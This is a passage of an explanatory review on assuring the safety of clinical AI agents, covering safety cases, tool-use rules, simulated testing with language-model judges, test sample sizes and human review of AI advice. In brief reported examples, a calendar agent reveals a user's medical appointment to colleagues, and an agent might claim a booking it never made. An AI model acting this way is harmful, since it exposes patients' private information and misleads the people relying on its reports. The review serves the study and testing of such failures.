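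The pattern for changing systems has a similar weakness. After each update, the team checks that the new version followed the approved change process, that it performs no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that live safety indicators remain within agreed limits. Lee and colleagues define "no worse" as "no statistically significant degradation". Suppose the old version of the cataract agent missed none of 300 test emergencies and the new version misses three. The difference is not statistically significant, but the clinic can no longer claim with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than one emergency in 100. The clinic should therefore repeat the original test of the claim as well as comparing versions.

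### The York thesis on clinical conversational agents

A template gives an argument its shape but does not supply the hazards. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a University of York doctoral thesis, sets out a method for finding them in systems that talk to patients. It has five phases:

1. Classify the ways in which the agent can fail.
2. Use SHARD or a form of HAZOP to link these failures to clinical hazards, and rate each hazard before applying any controls.
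3. Derive safety requirements for the whole system, the machine-learning model and its data.
4. Build the safety case in GSN.
5. Test the model, and interview engineers and clinicians about the analysis.

The failure taxonomy covers software, hardware, users and their surroundings. It divides software failures by component: recognising speech, understanding it, deciding what to do next, producing a reply, and presenting it to the user. For failures caused by machine learning, it also separates faults in the data from faults in the model.

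These distinctions help because failures that look the same to a patient may need different remedies. Suppose a patient says "a few specks" and the agent moves on to the next question. If the agent transcribed the words incorrectly, the clinic needs a better speech recogniser. If it transcribed them correctly but didn't connect them with floaters, the training data may have a gap. If it recorded floaters but didn't ask when they began, the fault is in how it manages the conversation.

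The requirements have three layers, covering the system, the model and the data. In one of Aftab's examples, the system must confirm its understanding of a critical symptom with the user before proceeding. An example for the model is that it must recognise at least 90% of critical statements. For the data, the team sets criteria for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy.

The layers have to work together, because a model that meets the 90% target can still miss one critical statement in ten. Whether the system requirement makes up for this depends on how the team interprets it. If the agent confirms only the symptoms it has recognised, it won't ask about the ones it missed. It would also have to read back negative answers, such as "So you have not noticed any new specks or floaters?", and even then a patient who thinks the specks are trivial may agree.

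Another safeguard is for the agent to measure its own uncertainty. Aftab tested this with Monte Carlo dropout on a small neural network that classifies patients' statements. The method runs the same statement through the network many times, with different parts randomly switched off each time. If the predictions vary widely, the agent can ask for clarification or decline to answer. Entropy expresses the uncertainty as a single number. It is 1 bit when the network gives two symptoms equal probability, and about 0.08 bits when it gives one of them 99%. The developer still has to choose the entropy at which the agent stops and asks.

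Aftab applied the full method to "Hinata", an agent deployed in NHS hospitals. The SHARD analysis examined flows such as speech-to-text conversion, the classification of what the patient meant, and the decisions entered by a human supervisor. Interviewees generally found the hazards realistic and the safety case useful for governance and communication. Applying the method to a deployed agent gives better evidence that it is practical than an invented example could, but does not show that it reduced harm. The thesis leaves the formal decision to accept the remaining risk to the organisations involved.

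Hinata's developers built it with RASA, a framework in which separate components interpret a statement and choose the next action, so it is not a language-model agent in the modern sense. Aftab says that parts of the method may be relevant to large language models but that the thesis does not establish this. A language model may interpret a statement, choose an action and write the reply in one process, in which case engineers cannot inspect each stage separately. They could still require the model to output symptom codes and test those against the 90% target.

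### Deriving rules for tools from STPA

Agents that use tools also need rules about their actions. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving these rules from STPA and enforcing them with separate software. In its example, an agent that can list events, change them and send email resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. Without any attack or tool failure, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues.

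To prevent this, the team starts with the people affected, including colleagues who never use the agent directly. It lists what each person values and turns each value into a loss to avoid. For example, a leak of private information is a loss for the user, who values privacy, and a delayed message is a loss for colleagues, who value prompt notice. The team then asks which actions could cause each loss and writes requirements to prevent those actions.

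Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements. Notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending an event about any change. Software cannot enforce words such as "private" and "promptly" until someone defines them. The team therefore rewrites the requirements as exact specifications:

- Treat all details of an event as private to the people attending it, and treat anything derived from those details as at least equally private. No email may contain information that is private from its recipient.
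- Follow every change to an event directly with one email to each person attending.

The first specification restricts where information can go, and the second restricts the order of tool calls. The team then sorts the resulting rules into four groups by how the software should enforce them. The table adds an invented version of the cataract agent that can read records, alert a nurse and move appointments.

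| Enforcement | Calendar agent | Cataract agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private information going into an email | One patient's record going into another patient's summary |
| Require | One email to each person attending after a change | An alert to a nurse after any call that ends early |
| Allow without asking | The first notification to each person attending | Saving the summary of a completed call |
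| Ask a person first | Including private information in an email | Moving a follow-up appointment |

The enforcing software intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, so the agent cannot ignore a rule. This is a stronger safeguard than written instructions, which GPT-4 and Llama-3 did not reliably follow in the earlier tests. The software asks a person to approve only risky or ambiguous actions, because users who had to approve every action would soon do so without reading the requests.

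The software needs each tool to be labelled with what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Many agents connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which treats such labels as optional hints. Doshi and colleagues would make them compulsory. They accept that an organisation may be able to trust the labels on its own tools, but say that tools from elsewhere would need some form of certification.

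They checked the approach with Alloy, a program that searches a logical model of a system for rule violations by examining every sequence of events up to a set length. Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify people under the rules. The result applies only to the logical model, not to a working agent, and the software for intercepting real tool calls had not yet been built.

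What such rules can guarantee is also limited. Doshi and colleagues mention the cautious option of blocking all email after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent probably has to list them to find a clash, so this rule would also block the notifications that the second specification requires. Another option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which keeps the private information out without blocking the message.

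Many rules for clinical agents are harder to enforce because they depend on what a patient meant. Software can guarantee that an alert follows whenever the agent records chest pain, but not that the agent will recognise "it feels tight" as chest pain. Spoken advice may not pass through a tool, so a rule on tool calls would not stop the agent from telling a patient to ignore new floaters. The clinic could use enforced rules for what the agent does with records, alerts and appointments, but would need test evidence for what it understands and says.

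### Three layers of checks

Once a team has several kinds of checks, it has to work out how much safety they provide together. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes dividing them according to when the necessary information becomes available. Its example is a care robot with instructions to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if a resident needs it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods:

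- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that omits the water or enters a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer compares current conditions with the operational domain model. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is taking place, and sets a speed limit for a dimly lit corridor.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements while it is acting.

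Each layer has a contract under which, if an assumption holds, the layer meets its guarantee with a stated probability. The user layer's guarantee that the plan is authorised and follows policy is the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee that the robot stays inside its domain is the functional layer's assumption.

The probability that a task is safe in all three respects follows from the chain rule of probability:

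P(safe) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O)

Here U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. If the team knows only the overall probability of each guarantee, it can still calculate that P(safe) is at least P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2, however the failures are related. With probabilities of 99%, 98% and 99%, the minimum is 96%, which would allow up to 400 unsafe tasks in 10,000.

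Each layer checks something different and all three must succeed, whereas the three controls on prescribing errors back each other up. The layers' failure rates can therefore add up. To limit unsafe tasks to one in 10,000, a team could allow each layer one failure in 30,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 90,000 independent, representative tasks per layer without a failure. But an agent's steps often affect one another, and the paper lists estimating probabilities from dependent data as an open problem.

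The paper argues that no single layer is enough, because some facts do not yet exist when the earlier checks are made. This is convincing for the robot, but it doesn't show that every agent needs the same three layers. The cataract agent works by telephone and has no movements to control. It learns about the patient's wishes and circumstances throughout the call, so it would have to repeat its checks after each answer.

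As supporting evidence, the paper cites a benchmark on which none of 16 agents achieved a safety score above 60%. The agents scored lower on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%). This gap is consistent with the need to check actions as well as text, but the benchmark does not test the three-layer design, which the paper presents as a sketch.

### Giving an agent more authority as evidence accumulates

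A clinic also has to decide how much an agent may do without a person's approval. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, published a framework for this decision on 13 October 2026. It applies to agents that perform clinical functions and is not binding. According to a legal summary by Kallur, its central principle is that an agent should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through continued performance. The framework asks four questions:

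1. What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
2. What evidence shows that it can perform the function, and what happens if it fails?
3. What may it do, and under whose oversight?
4. Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

The AMA recommends revisiting the second and third questions frequently. The review should be more rigorous when the consequences are more serious, and responsibility should reflect each party's authority, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. These questions address many of the same issues as a deployment safety case but do not require a written argument connecting the answers. Kallur does not report any trial of the framework.

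Ufonia describes a similar progression for Dora, which suggests that the principle is workable. In AI Engineer's account, a new version must first pass simulated calls run with MATRIX, a framework that Lim, He and colleagues (2025) describe. It then goes through user testing, supervised use with real patients and monitored deployment, gaining independence as the evidence grows. The company records which hazard each call, dataset and fixed prompt version concerns. This description comes from the developer and gives no numerical thresholds for moving between stages.

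The cataract clinic would need such thresholds before nurses could stop reading the summaries of "no concern" calls. To justify the change, the clinic would need nurses to check recordings, because a summary does not reveal a missed symptom. If they checked 3,000 representative "no concern" calls and found no missed symptoms, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence, and the clinic would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

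Giving the agent more authority can also stop the clinic from collecting the kind of evidence that justified the change. Once nurses stop reviewing "no concern" calls, the clinic may no longer notice when the agent gets worse. The clinic should keep checking a random sample of recordings and decide in advance what result would bring back full review. Full review should also resume automatically when the supplier updates the base model, and continue until the clinic has repeated its tests on the new version.

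## What simulation and testing can show

A clinic cannot repeat its tests on patients after every update. In a simulation, the agent talks to a second program that plays the patient, so a team can run thousands of calls and choose how many involve a torn retina or an impatient relative. MATRIX, developed by Dora's maker Ufonia and University of York researchers, is a detailed example for agents that take a medical history.

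### From a hazard list to simulated calls

Lim and colleagues began with a safety analysis based on SACE. In workshops with developers, a clinician and a safety practitioner, they listed 17 types of patient input, such as reporting an emergency, making small talk or correcting the agent's summary. They defined 28 behaviours expected of the agent in response, and used SHARD to find 40 hazardous scenarios in which it departs from them. For example, when a patient corrects the summary, the agent should change it and read it back, and the hazard is that it repeats the old answer.

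Language models then play two roles. PatBot plays the patient, following a script that sets the symptoms and the behaviour to act out. BehvJudge reads the finished transcript alongside the expected behaviours and hazards for that scenario, and returns a pass or fail with reasons.

The researchers tested five models as the agent, using 14 scenarios in each of ten clinical pathways, including cataract follow-up, heart failure and hernia surgery. They ran each scenario three times, for 420 dialogues per model and 2,100 in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 69% of its dialogues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 61%, Llama 3 70B 47% and Llama 3 8B 20%. On average, the five models did best at not claiming to be human (81%). They did worst in emergencies, passing 18% of dialogues when the emergency was related to the pathway and 33% when it was unrelated.

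To pass an emergency scenario, an agent had to recognise the emergency, explain the guidance for that pathway, and then continue with its symptom questions. Advising the patient to call an ambulance could count as a failure if the guidance did not support it. The 18% therefore does not mean that the models missed 82% of emergencies, because the failures include both agents that ignored a sudden loss of vision and agents that sent for help too readily. The invented cataract agent, which stops its questions and tells a patient with chest pain to call 999, might also fail. A clinic that borrows the MATRIX scenarios would have to rewrite the pass criteria to match its own safety requirements.

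All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Later studies tested newer models on different tasks, so they do not show how much higher those models would score on MATRIX.

### A language model as judge

Lim and colleagues tested BehvJudge on 240 dialogues. A language model wrote 80 safe dialogues, then rewrote each one twice, adding a hazard each time. Ten clinicians each labelled 24 dialogues from one pathway, for comparison with six candidate models. The table shows results for the clinicians and three of the models. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous dialogues that the judge caught, and specificity is the share of safe ones that it passed. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of the judge's alarms that were correct.

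| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 95% | 84% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 84% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 93% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 95% | 0.87 |

The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge because it missed almost none of the hazards. However, a model had inserted these hazards on instruction, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Only one clinician labelled each dialogue, so some of the clinicians' "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements. With only 160 hazardous dialogues in the sample, even a judge that caught them all could, at 95% confidence, be missing almost 2% of such hazards.

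Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the five-model comparison, in which it was also tested and came first. A judge from another company would help to rule out favouritism. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues made this check in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), using a Gemini model that they had trained to interview psychiatric patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Gemini judge scored the trained version 0.27 higher than the original, while an OpenAI judge scored it 0.17 higher.

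False alarms become a bigger problem when hazards are rare. Two-thirds of the dialogues in the MATRIX test contained a hazard. If only ten of 10,000 calls did, a judge with the sensitivity and specificity of Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably catch all ten. But it would flag about 1,600 safe calls, so only about one alarm in 160 would be correct.

Judges that give a score instead of a verdict need even more scrutiny. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) built an illustrative system for assessing a patient's risks before surgery. One agent plays the anaesthetist and summarises the risks from the patient's record. Others play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own summaries, which a judge then compares.

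The researchers' main example is bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs permanently sensitive to high levels of oxygen. Anaesthetists routinely give high levels of oxygen, which can cause fatal lung damage in these patients even years after the chemotherapy. The only warning of this risk may be an old entry in a long medical record.

The judge scores agreement out of 100. It gives up to 30 points each for covering the specialist's risks and including critical items, 20 for correctness, and 10 each for the order of priorities and the recommended actions. If the anaesthetist agent misses a critical item, it can get at most 40% of the points for that category, but with full marks elsewhere it would still score 82, a "medium" grade. The design therefore caps the total at 69 after a major miss and sends the case to a person.

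This safeguard fails if the specialist agent also misses the bleomycin, because the two summaries then agree and the score can be high. Clegg and colleagues also found that the model's description of its scoring did not match its instructions. The model described coverage as a simple ratio, which the prompt did not require, and the prompt said to "penalise" errors without defining how many points to deduct. They recommend defining each measure numerically, using ordinary software for the arithmetic and linking every judgement to evidence in the record. They did not measure how often the system made mistakes.

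BehvJudge avoids some of these difficulties because it gives a yes-or-no verdict on specified hazards. A pass is therefore not evidence about hazards that the safety analysis missed.

### How closely simulated patients resemble real ones

To choose a model for PatBot, a human factors researcher ranked 28 transcripts by realism, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked highest. Thirteen members of the public then read four pairs of transcripts, each with one simulated and one real patient. In three of the four pairs, most thought the simulated conversation was more realistic. Their reasons differed, with some thinking that real patients give short answers and others expecting them to be imprecise. Lim and colleagues concluded that a test needs a variety of patients rather than one ideal patient.

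A transcript can look realistic without showing how the agent would perform with real people. Schmidgall and colleagues came closer to measuring that performance by running the original and trained versions of their agent through the same 60 scenarios, once with psychiatrists playing the patients and once with a simulator. The same automated judge scored both sets of conversations.

With simulated patients, both versions scored higher, and the gain from training rose from 0.21 to 0.34. The trained agent's median interview was also shorter, at 16 turns instead of 60. The simulator correctly showed that training had helped, but it exaggerated the benefit by about 60%. It also did not reliably show which scenarios had improved, since the correlation between the gains in the two settings was only 0.14 and the data were consistent with no correlation. The psychiatrists were acting as patients,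 so the simulator was not compared with real patients. A safety case could use such a simulation to support the claim that a new version is better than the old one, but not to estimate how often the new one will fail.

A simulated patient may also fail to convey the condition in its script. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated the suicide risk of simulated users, and their ratings matched the scripted level only 71.6% of the time. If a user scripted as high-risk comes across as low-risk, the test may penalise a chatbot for a sensible response.

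An accurate count of recorded harms can still be misleading. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) compared several simulated therapists with a deliberately harmful one. The harmful therapist's patients had fewer recorded self-harm crises, probably because they dropped out of therapy before they could report one. The cataract clinic could make the same mistake if it counted emergencies per 1,000 calls without checking how many patients had hung up.

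### Patients who interrupt

Most simulated patients wait for the agent to finish speaking. In *When Patients Cut In*, Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 real cataract follow-up calls and found that patients talked over the agent during a safety-critical part of 20 of them. When this happens, many voice systems stop speaking and keep only the words the patient has already heard. The language model then has to work out what it still needs to say.

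The researchers simulated interruptions of a question about redness and of advice about light sensitivity. They tested four fast models with extended reasoning switched off, because a patient on the phone cannot wait several seconds for each reply. The table shows how often each model failed to ask the full question or give all the required advice.

| What the patient does | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
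|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "no" before the agent finishes the question | 40% | 83% | 77% | 37% |
| Raises another symptom during the question | 0% | 23% | 50% | 30% |
| Says "okay, thanks" partway through the advice | 23% | 73% | 100% | 83% |
| Changes the subject partway through the advice | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 30 trials. Without interruptions, failures were rare, although Llama omitted some of the advice in four trials. Leaving out any required point counted as a failure, so a failure did not necessarily endanger the patient. However, the missing advice could include when to seek urgent help.

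The researchers tried to fix this by instructing the agents to return to unfinished advice after a change of subject, but three of the four models still failed every time and the fourth failed nine times out of ten. Small differences in the patient's wording also affected failure rates. When the patient said "sorry to interrupt" before raising another symptom, Gemini's failure rate on the redness question fell from 67% to 0%, but GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 60% to 77%. A developer who scripted only polite patients could therefore choose the wrong model.

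Patients changed the subject or corrected the agent in only three of the 27 interruptions in the real calls. At a rate of three in 35 calls, a service that makes 10,000 calls a year would have roughly 850 such interruptions, though only some would cut off advice. Ellis and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, keeping a separate checklist of what the call must cover, so that an interrupted item stays open until the agent completes it. Their simulations used text and so did not include tone of voice, timing or speech-recognition errors.

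### How the answer format affects the result

One of the most widely reported failures of medical AI in 2026 came from a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reports how the service responded to 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. In 52% of its responses to emergency cases, the service did not tell the patient to go to an emergency department immediately. In these cases it usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

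This figure comes from 33 of 64 responses about only two conditions. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It made no such error in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. The results suggest a weakness with emergencies that are still developing, but they do not show that the service misses half of all emergencies.

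The prompt required a single letter from A to D as the triage decision and told the model to choose even if it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergency cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used one version of each case and varied the format:

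- With the original wording and format, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses.
- With the case rewritten as a patient might describe it, and a free-text answer, the figure was 50%.
- With the same rewritten case but a one-letter answer, it was 21%.

In free text, the models often gave conditional advice. For suspected ketoacidosis, they told the patient to check their ketones now, get seen the same day, and go to an emergency department if the result was high or the patient could not check. Two language-model judges often scored this as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician reviewed two of these answers and considered both safe. The models gave separate responses in each format, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from the advice rather than the scoring.

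The format does not fully explain the results. When the asthma case described only symptoms, most responses in every format recommended something less urgent than immediate emergency care, although the clinician doubted that emergency care was the only acceptable answer. A fairer test would let the model ask questions and give it scripted replies, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend. For the cataract agent, the clinic should score what the agent does, such as whether it tells the patient to call 999 and alerts a nurse.

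The error rate was lower in a test of psychiatric emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 trials, or 5.5%. Across all levels of urgency, 763 of 786 wrong answers recommended faster care than the case required. Each message contained all the relevant facts in about 560 words, so the study did not test whether a chatbot could get them by asking questions.

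### Testing whole trajectories

Tests of an agent that uses tools need to cover its trajectory, meaning the full sequence of its decisions, tool calls and replies, rather than only its final message. An agent might tell a patient that it has booked an appointment when it hasn't, or book the right appointment after opening the wrong patient's record. Checking each tool separately would not reveal either mistake.

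In *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested an appointment-booking agent with eight tools in 680 synthetic scenarios. Each scenario specified the conversation so far, the expected sequence of tool calls, the criteria for success and any prohibited behaviour. The agent completed 91.8% of its tasks. It handled 96% of the 150 safety scenarios correctly and failed six. With so few scenarios, the true failure rate on similar cases could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

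Marking an agent against an expected sequence of steps is easy, but it can penalise an agent that reaches the right result by another safe route. An agent with three reasonable choices at each of ten steps could take 59,049 different paths. A team could instead check that every path obeys the agent's rules for tool calls, such as alerting a nurse after any call that ends early. The team should also test what happens when a tool fails, such as when the alert does not reach the nurse.

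Some failures appear only over time. *SimAI* (2026), a simulator of mental-health patients, exposed unsafe responses in long conversations with vulnerable users. Changes over weeks or months have received less attention. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that 105 focused on behaviour and only 14 on whether a system remains valid over time. These counts measure how much researchers have published, not how good the methods are.

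### How many calls a claim needs

Suppose that the cataract clinic wants to claim that its agent makes a dangerous error in fewer than one call in 10,000. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n calls is (1 − p)^n. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the clinic needs enough error-free calls to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n ≈ 3/p. When p is one in 10,000, the clinic needs about 30,000 calls without a dangerous error. If it finds one error, it needs about 47,400 calls with no other errors to support the same claim.

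Published tests are much smaller. If Hasan and colleagues' agent had passed all 150 safety scenarios, the result would have supported only a claim that it fails at most once in 50 scenarios. A perfect score on the 420 MATRIX dialogues would have supported a claim of at most one failure in 140.

The calculation also assumes that the clinic notices every error. If its judge catches only 80% of them, as Llama 3.3 70B did in the MATRIX test, the rate of detected errors is 0.8p, and the clinic needs about 3/(0.8p) calls, or 37,400 using the unrounded value in place of 3.

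False alarms may be a greater burden. A judge with 84% specificity, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, would send about 4,800 of 30,000 safe calls to human review. The clinicians in the MATRIX study took about five minutes per transcript, so this would take 400 hours. GPT-4.1 had slightly lower sensitivity but higher specificity. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the clinic would need about 32,600 calls but would review only 2,300 of them. This would roughly halve the review work if GPT-4.1 performed as well on the clinic's calls as it did on synthetic dialogues. The clinic would also have to allow for errors that its reviewers miss.

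Simulation can reduce the number of test calls needed by concentrating on the dangerous ones. Suppose that one call in 100 involves a symptom that needs urgent care, and that the agent can make a dangerous error only in those calls. To stay within a limit of one dangerous error in 10,000 calls, the agent can mishandle at most one urgent call in 100. To support a claim that it meets this limit, the clinic needs only about 300 urgent calls without an error. But simulation cannot show how common urgent calls are, or that the other calls are harmless. The clinic would need evidence from real patients for both.

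### Which assumptions simulation breaks

The 3/p rule assumes that the test calls are independent, that they represent the real mix of calls, and that the system stays the same. Independence is especially hard to achieve in simulation. A simulator can generate thousands of calls from a few hundred scripts, but repeated runs of one script tend to succeed or fail together. For example, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis message in all 16 versions of one case about suicidal thoughts, but in none of them after researchers added laboratory results and vital signs.

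In the extreme case, where each script either always passes or always fails, running 300 scripts 100 times each would provide no more information than running each once. The clinic could then claim a limit of one error in 100, not one in 10,000, despite having made 30,000 calls. The psychiatric triage results show a milder version of this effect. If all 415 emergency trials had been independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 5.5% error rate would have been about 4% to 8%. Weilnhammer and colleagues allowed for the repeated use of similar cases and the same chatbots, and got an interval of 1.8% to 15.9%, about as wide as 50 independent trials would give.

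Simulations usually violate the assumption of a realistic mix on purpose, because a realistic mix would contain few emergencies. The clinic can correct for this by weighting each type of call by how often it occurs in practice. But it cannot weight a type of call that nobody thought of, and weighting does not correct for simulated patients who are easier to interview than real ones. According to AI Engineer, Ufonia treats simulation as necessary but not sufficient.

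The remaining assumption is that the system does not change. Other kinds of testing rely on it too, but it is easy to break when tests cost little to run. At Ufonia, software uses past failures to propose new prompts, MATRIX tests them, and the team revises its data if a prompt fails. This is a sensible way to improve an agent, but a pass after several attempts is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. An agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a 3/p test. If a team tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The clinic should therefore test the final version on new scripts that nobody used during development.

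The model may also change or disappear after the test. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran their main trials in March 2026. When they tried to rerun some missing trials in August, they could not rerun six because their service no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4. The clinic should record the exact versions of the agent, the simulated patient and the judge. If the simulated patient or the judge changes, the clinic should run the old and new versions side by side before comparing scores. Otherwise, it may conclude that the agent is safer when the judge is just more lenient.

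## Experiments on human review as a safeguard

Even after thorough testing, the cataract clinic relies on a nurse who reads every summary. Many safety cases for medical AI depend on a similar control: the software advises and a clinician makes the final decision. This establishes who is in charge, but not how many of the software's errors the clinician will stop. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), official guidance routinely calls for a person to oversee clinical AI, but seldom specifies at which point in the work that person should step in or how a hospital could check that the oversight works.

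Researchers can measure how well human review works. In the simulated intensive care ward described earlier, 38 doctors stopped 83% of unsafe sepsis recommendations. Other experiments have found much lower rates.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a mid-2025 experiment in which researchers in Pakistan tested for this bias in 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor received six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted the tool, and the doctors exposed to flawed advice did significantly worse.

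*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's preprint, describes the trial as a test of whether doctors trained in AI are vulnerable to automation bias even when using the tool is voluntary. The result suggests that they are. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category on the standard scale for breast imaging.

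| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. When the software marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. A safety case that relies on "a radiologist" should therefore state how experienced the radiologist must be.

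Reviewers sometimes overrule software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the first reader was AI as when it was human. However, the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with an AI first reader (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%). Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

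### When AI support improves decisions

An AI tool that sometimes gives wrong advice may still help more patients than it harms if it is usually right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably meaning the odds), while wrong advice lowered accuracy below its level without AI.

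Early trials found little overall benefit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it appear to have missed much of its potential benefit.

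More recent results are better on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises meta-analyses published this year, in which clinicians assisted by language models outperformed unassisted clinicians on several measures of diagnosis, though the size of the benefit varied widely and the studies had a substantial risk of bias. The timing of the advice may also matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that arrived while doctors were still questioning the patient. It concludes that the value of such tools may depend on how they fit into the doctor's reasoning, and reports a sign of over-reliance.

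*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial that used AI to help doctors judge AI advice. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

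The trial shows that a second automated opinion can improve decisions when some of the first advice is wrong. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show that these doctors did better than doctors working without AI. It also tested the two cues together, so it can't separate their effects. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because other models may detect a deliberate error more easily than a mistake they would make themselves.

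### Errors in drafted notes and messages

Reviewing a draft is different from choosing a diagnosis, because the reviewer has to compare the text with a conversation or record. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that reviewing notes produced by speech recognition reduced their rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors often produce odd sentences, whereas a language model's mistakes may read naturally.

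Omissions are a particular concern because there is nothing on the page to correct. Evidence on how well people notice them is mixed. *For the record* suggests that they may be especially hard to find, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught planted omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors.

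*CARE* (2026) tested whether automated flags help clinicians find omissions that arose naturally in AI summaries. In a preliminary study, the researchers randomly assigned each document to be reviewed with or without flags. The flags alone covered 56.7% of the true omissions, and clinicians independently highlighted only about half of the flagged items, so the flags pointed to many things that clinicians might have overlooked. Yet in the 70 edited summaries that the researchers checked, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not clinicians saw the flags. Documents had an average of 25 flags each, which may have been too many for clinicians to act on.

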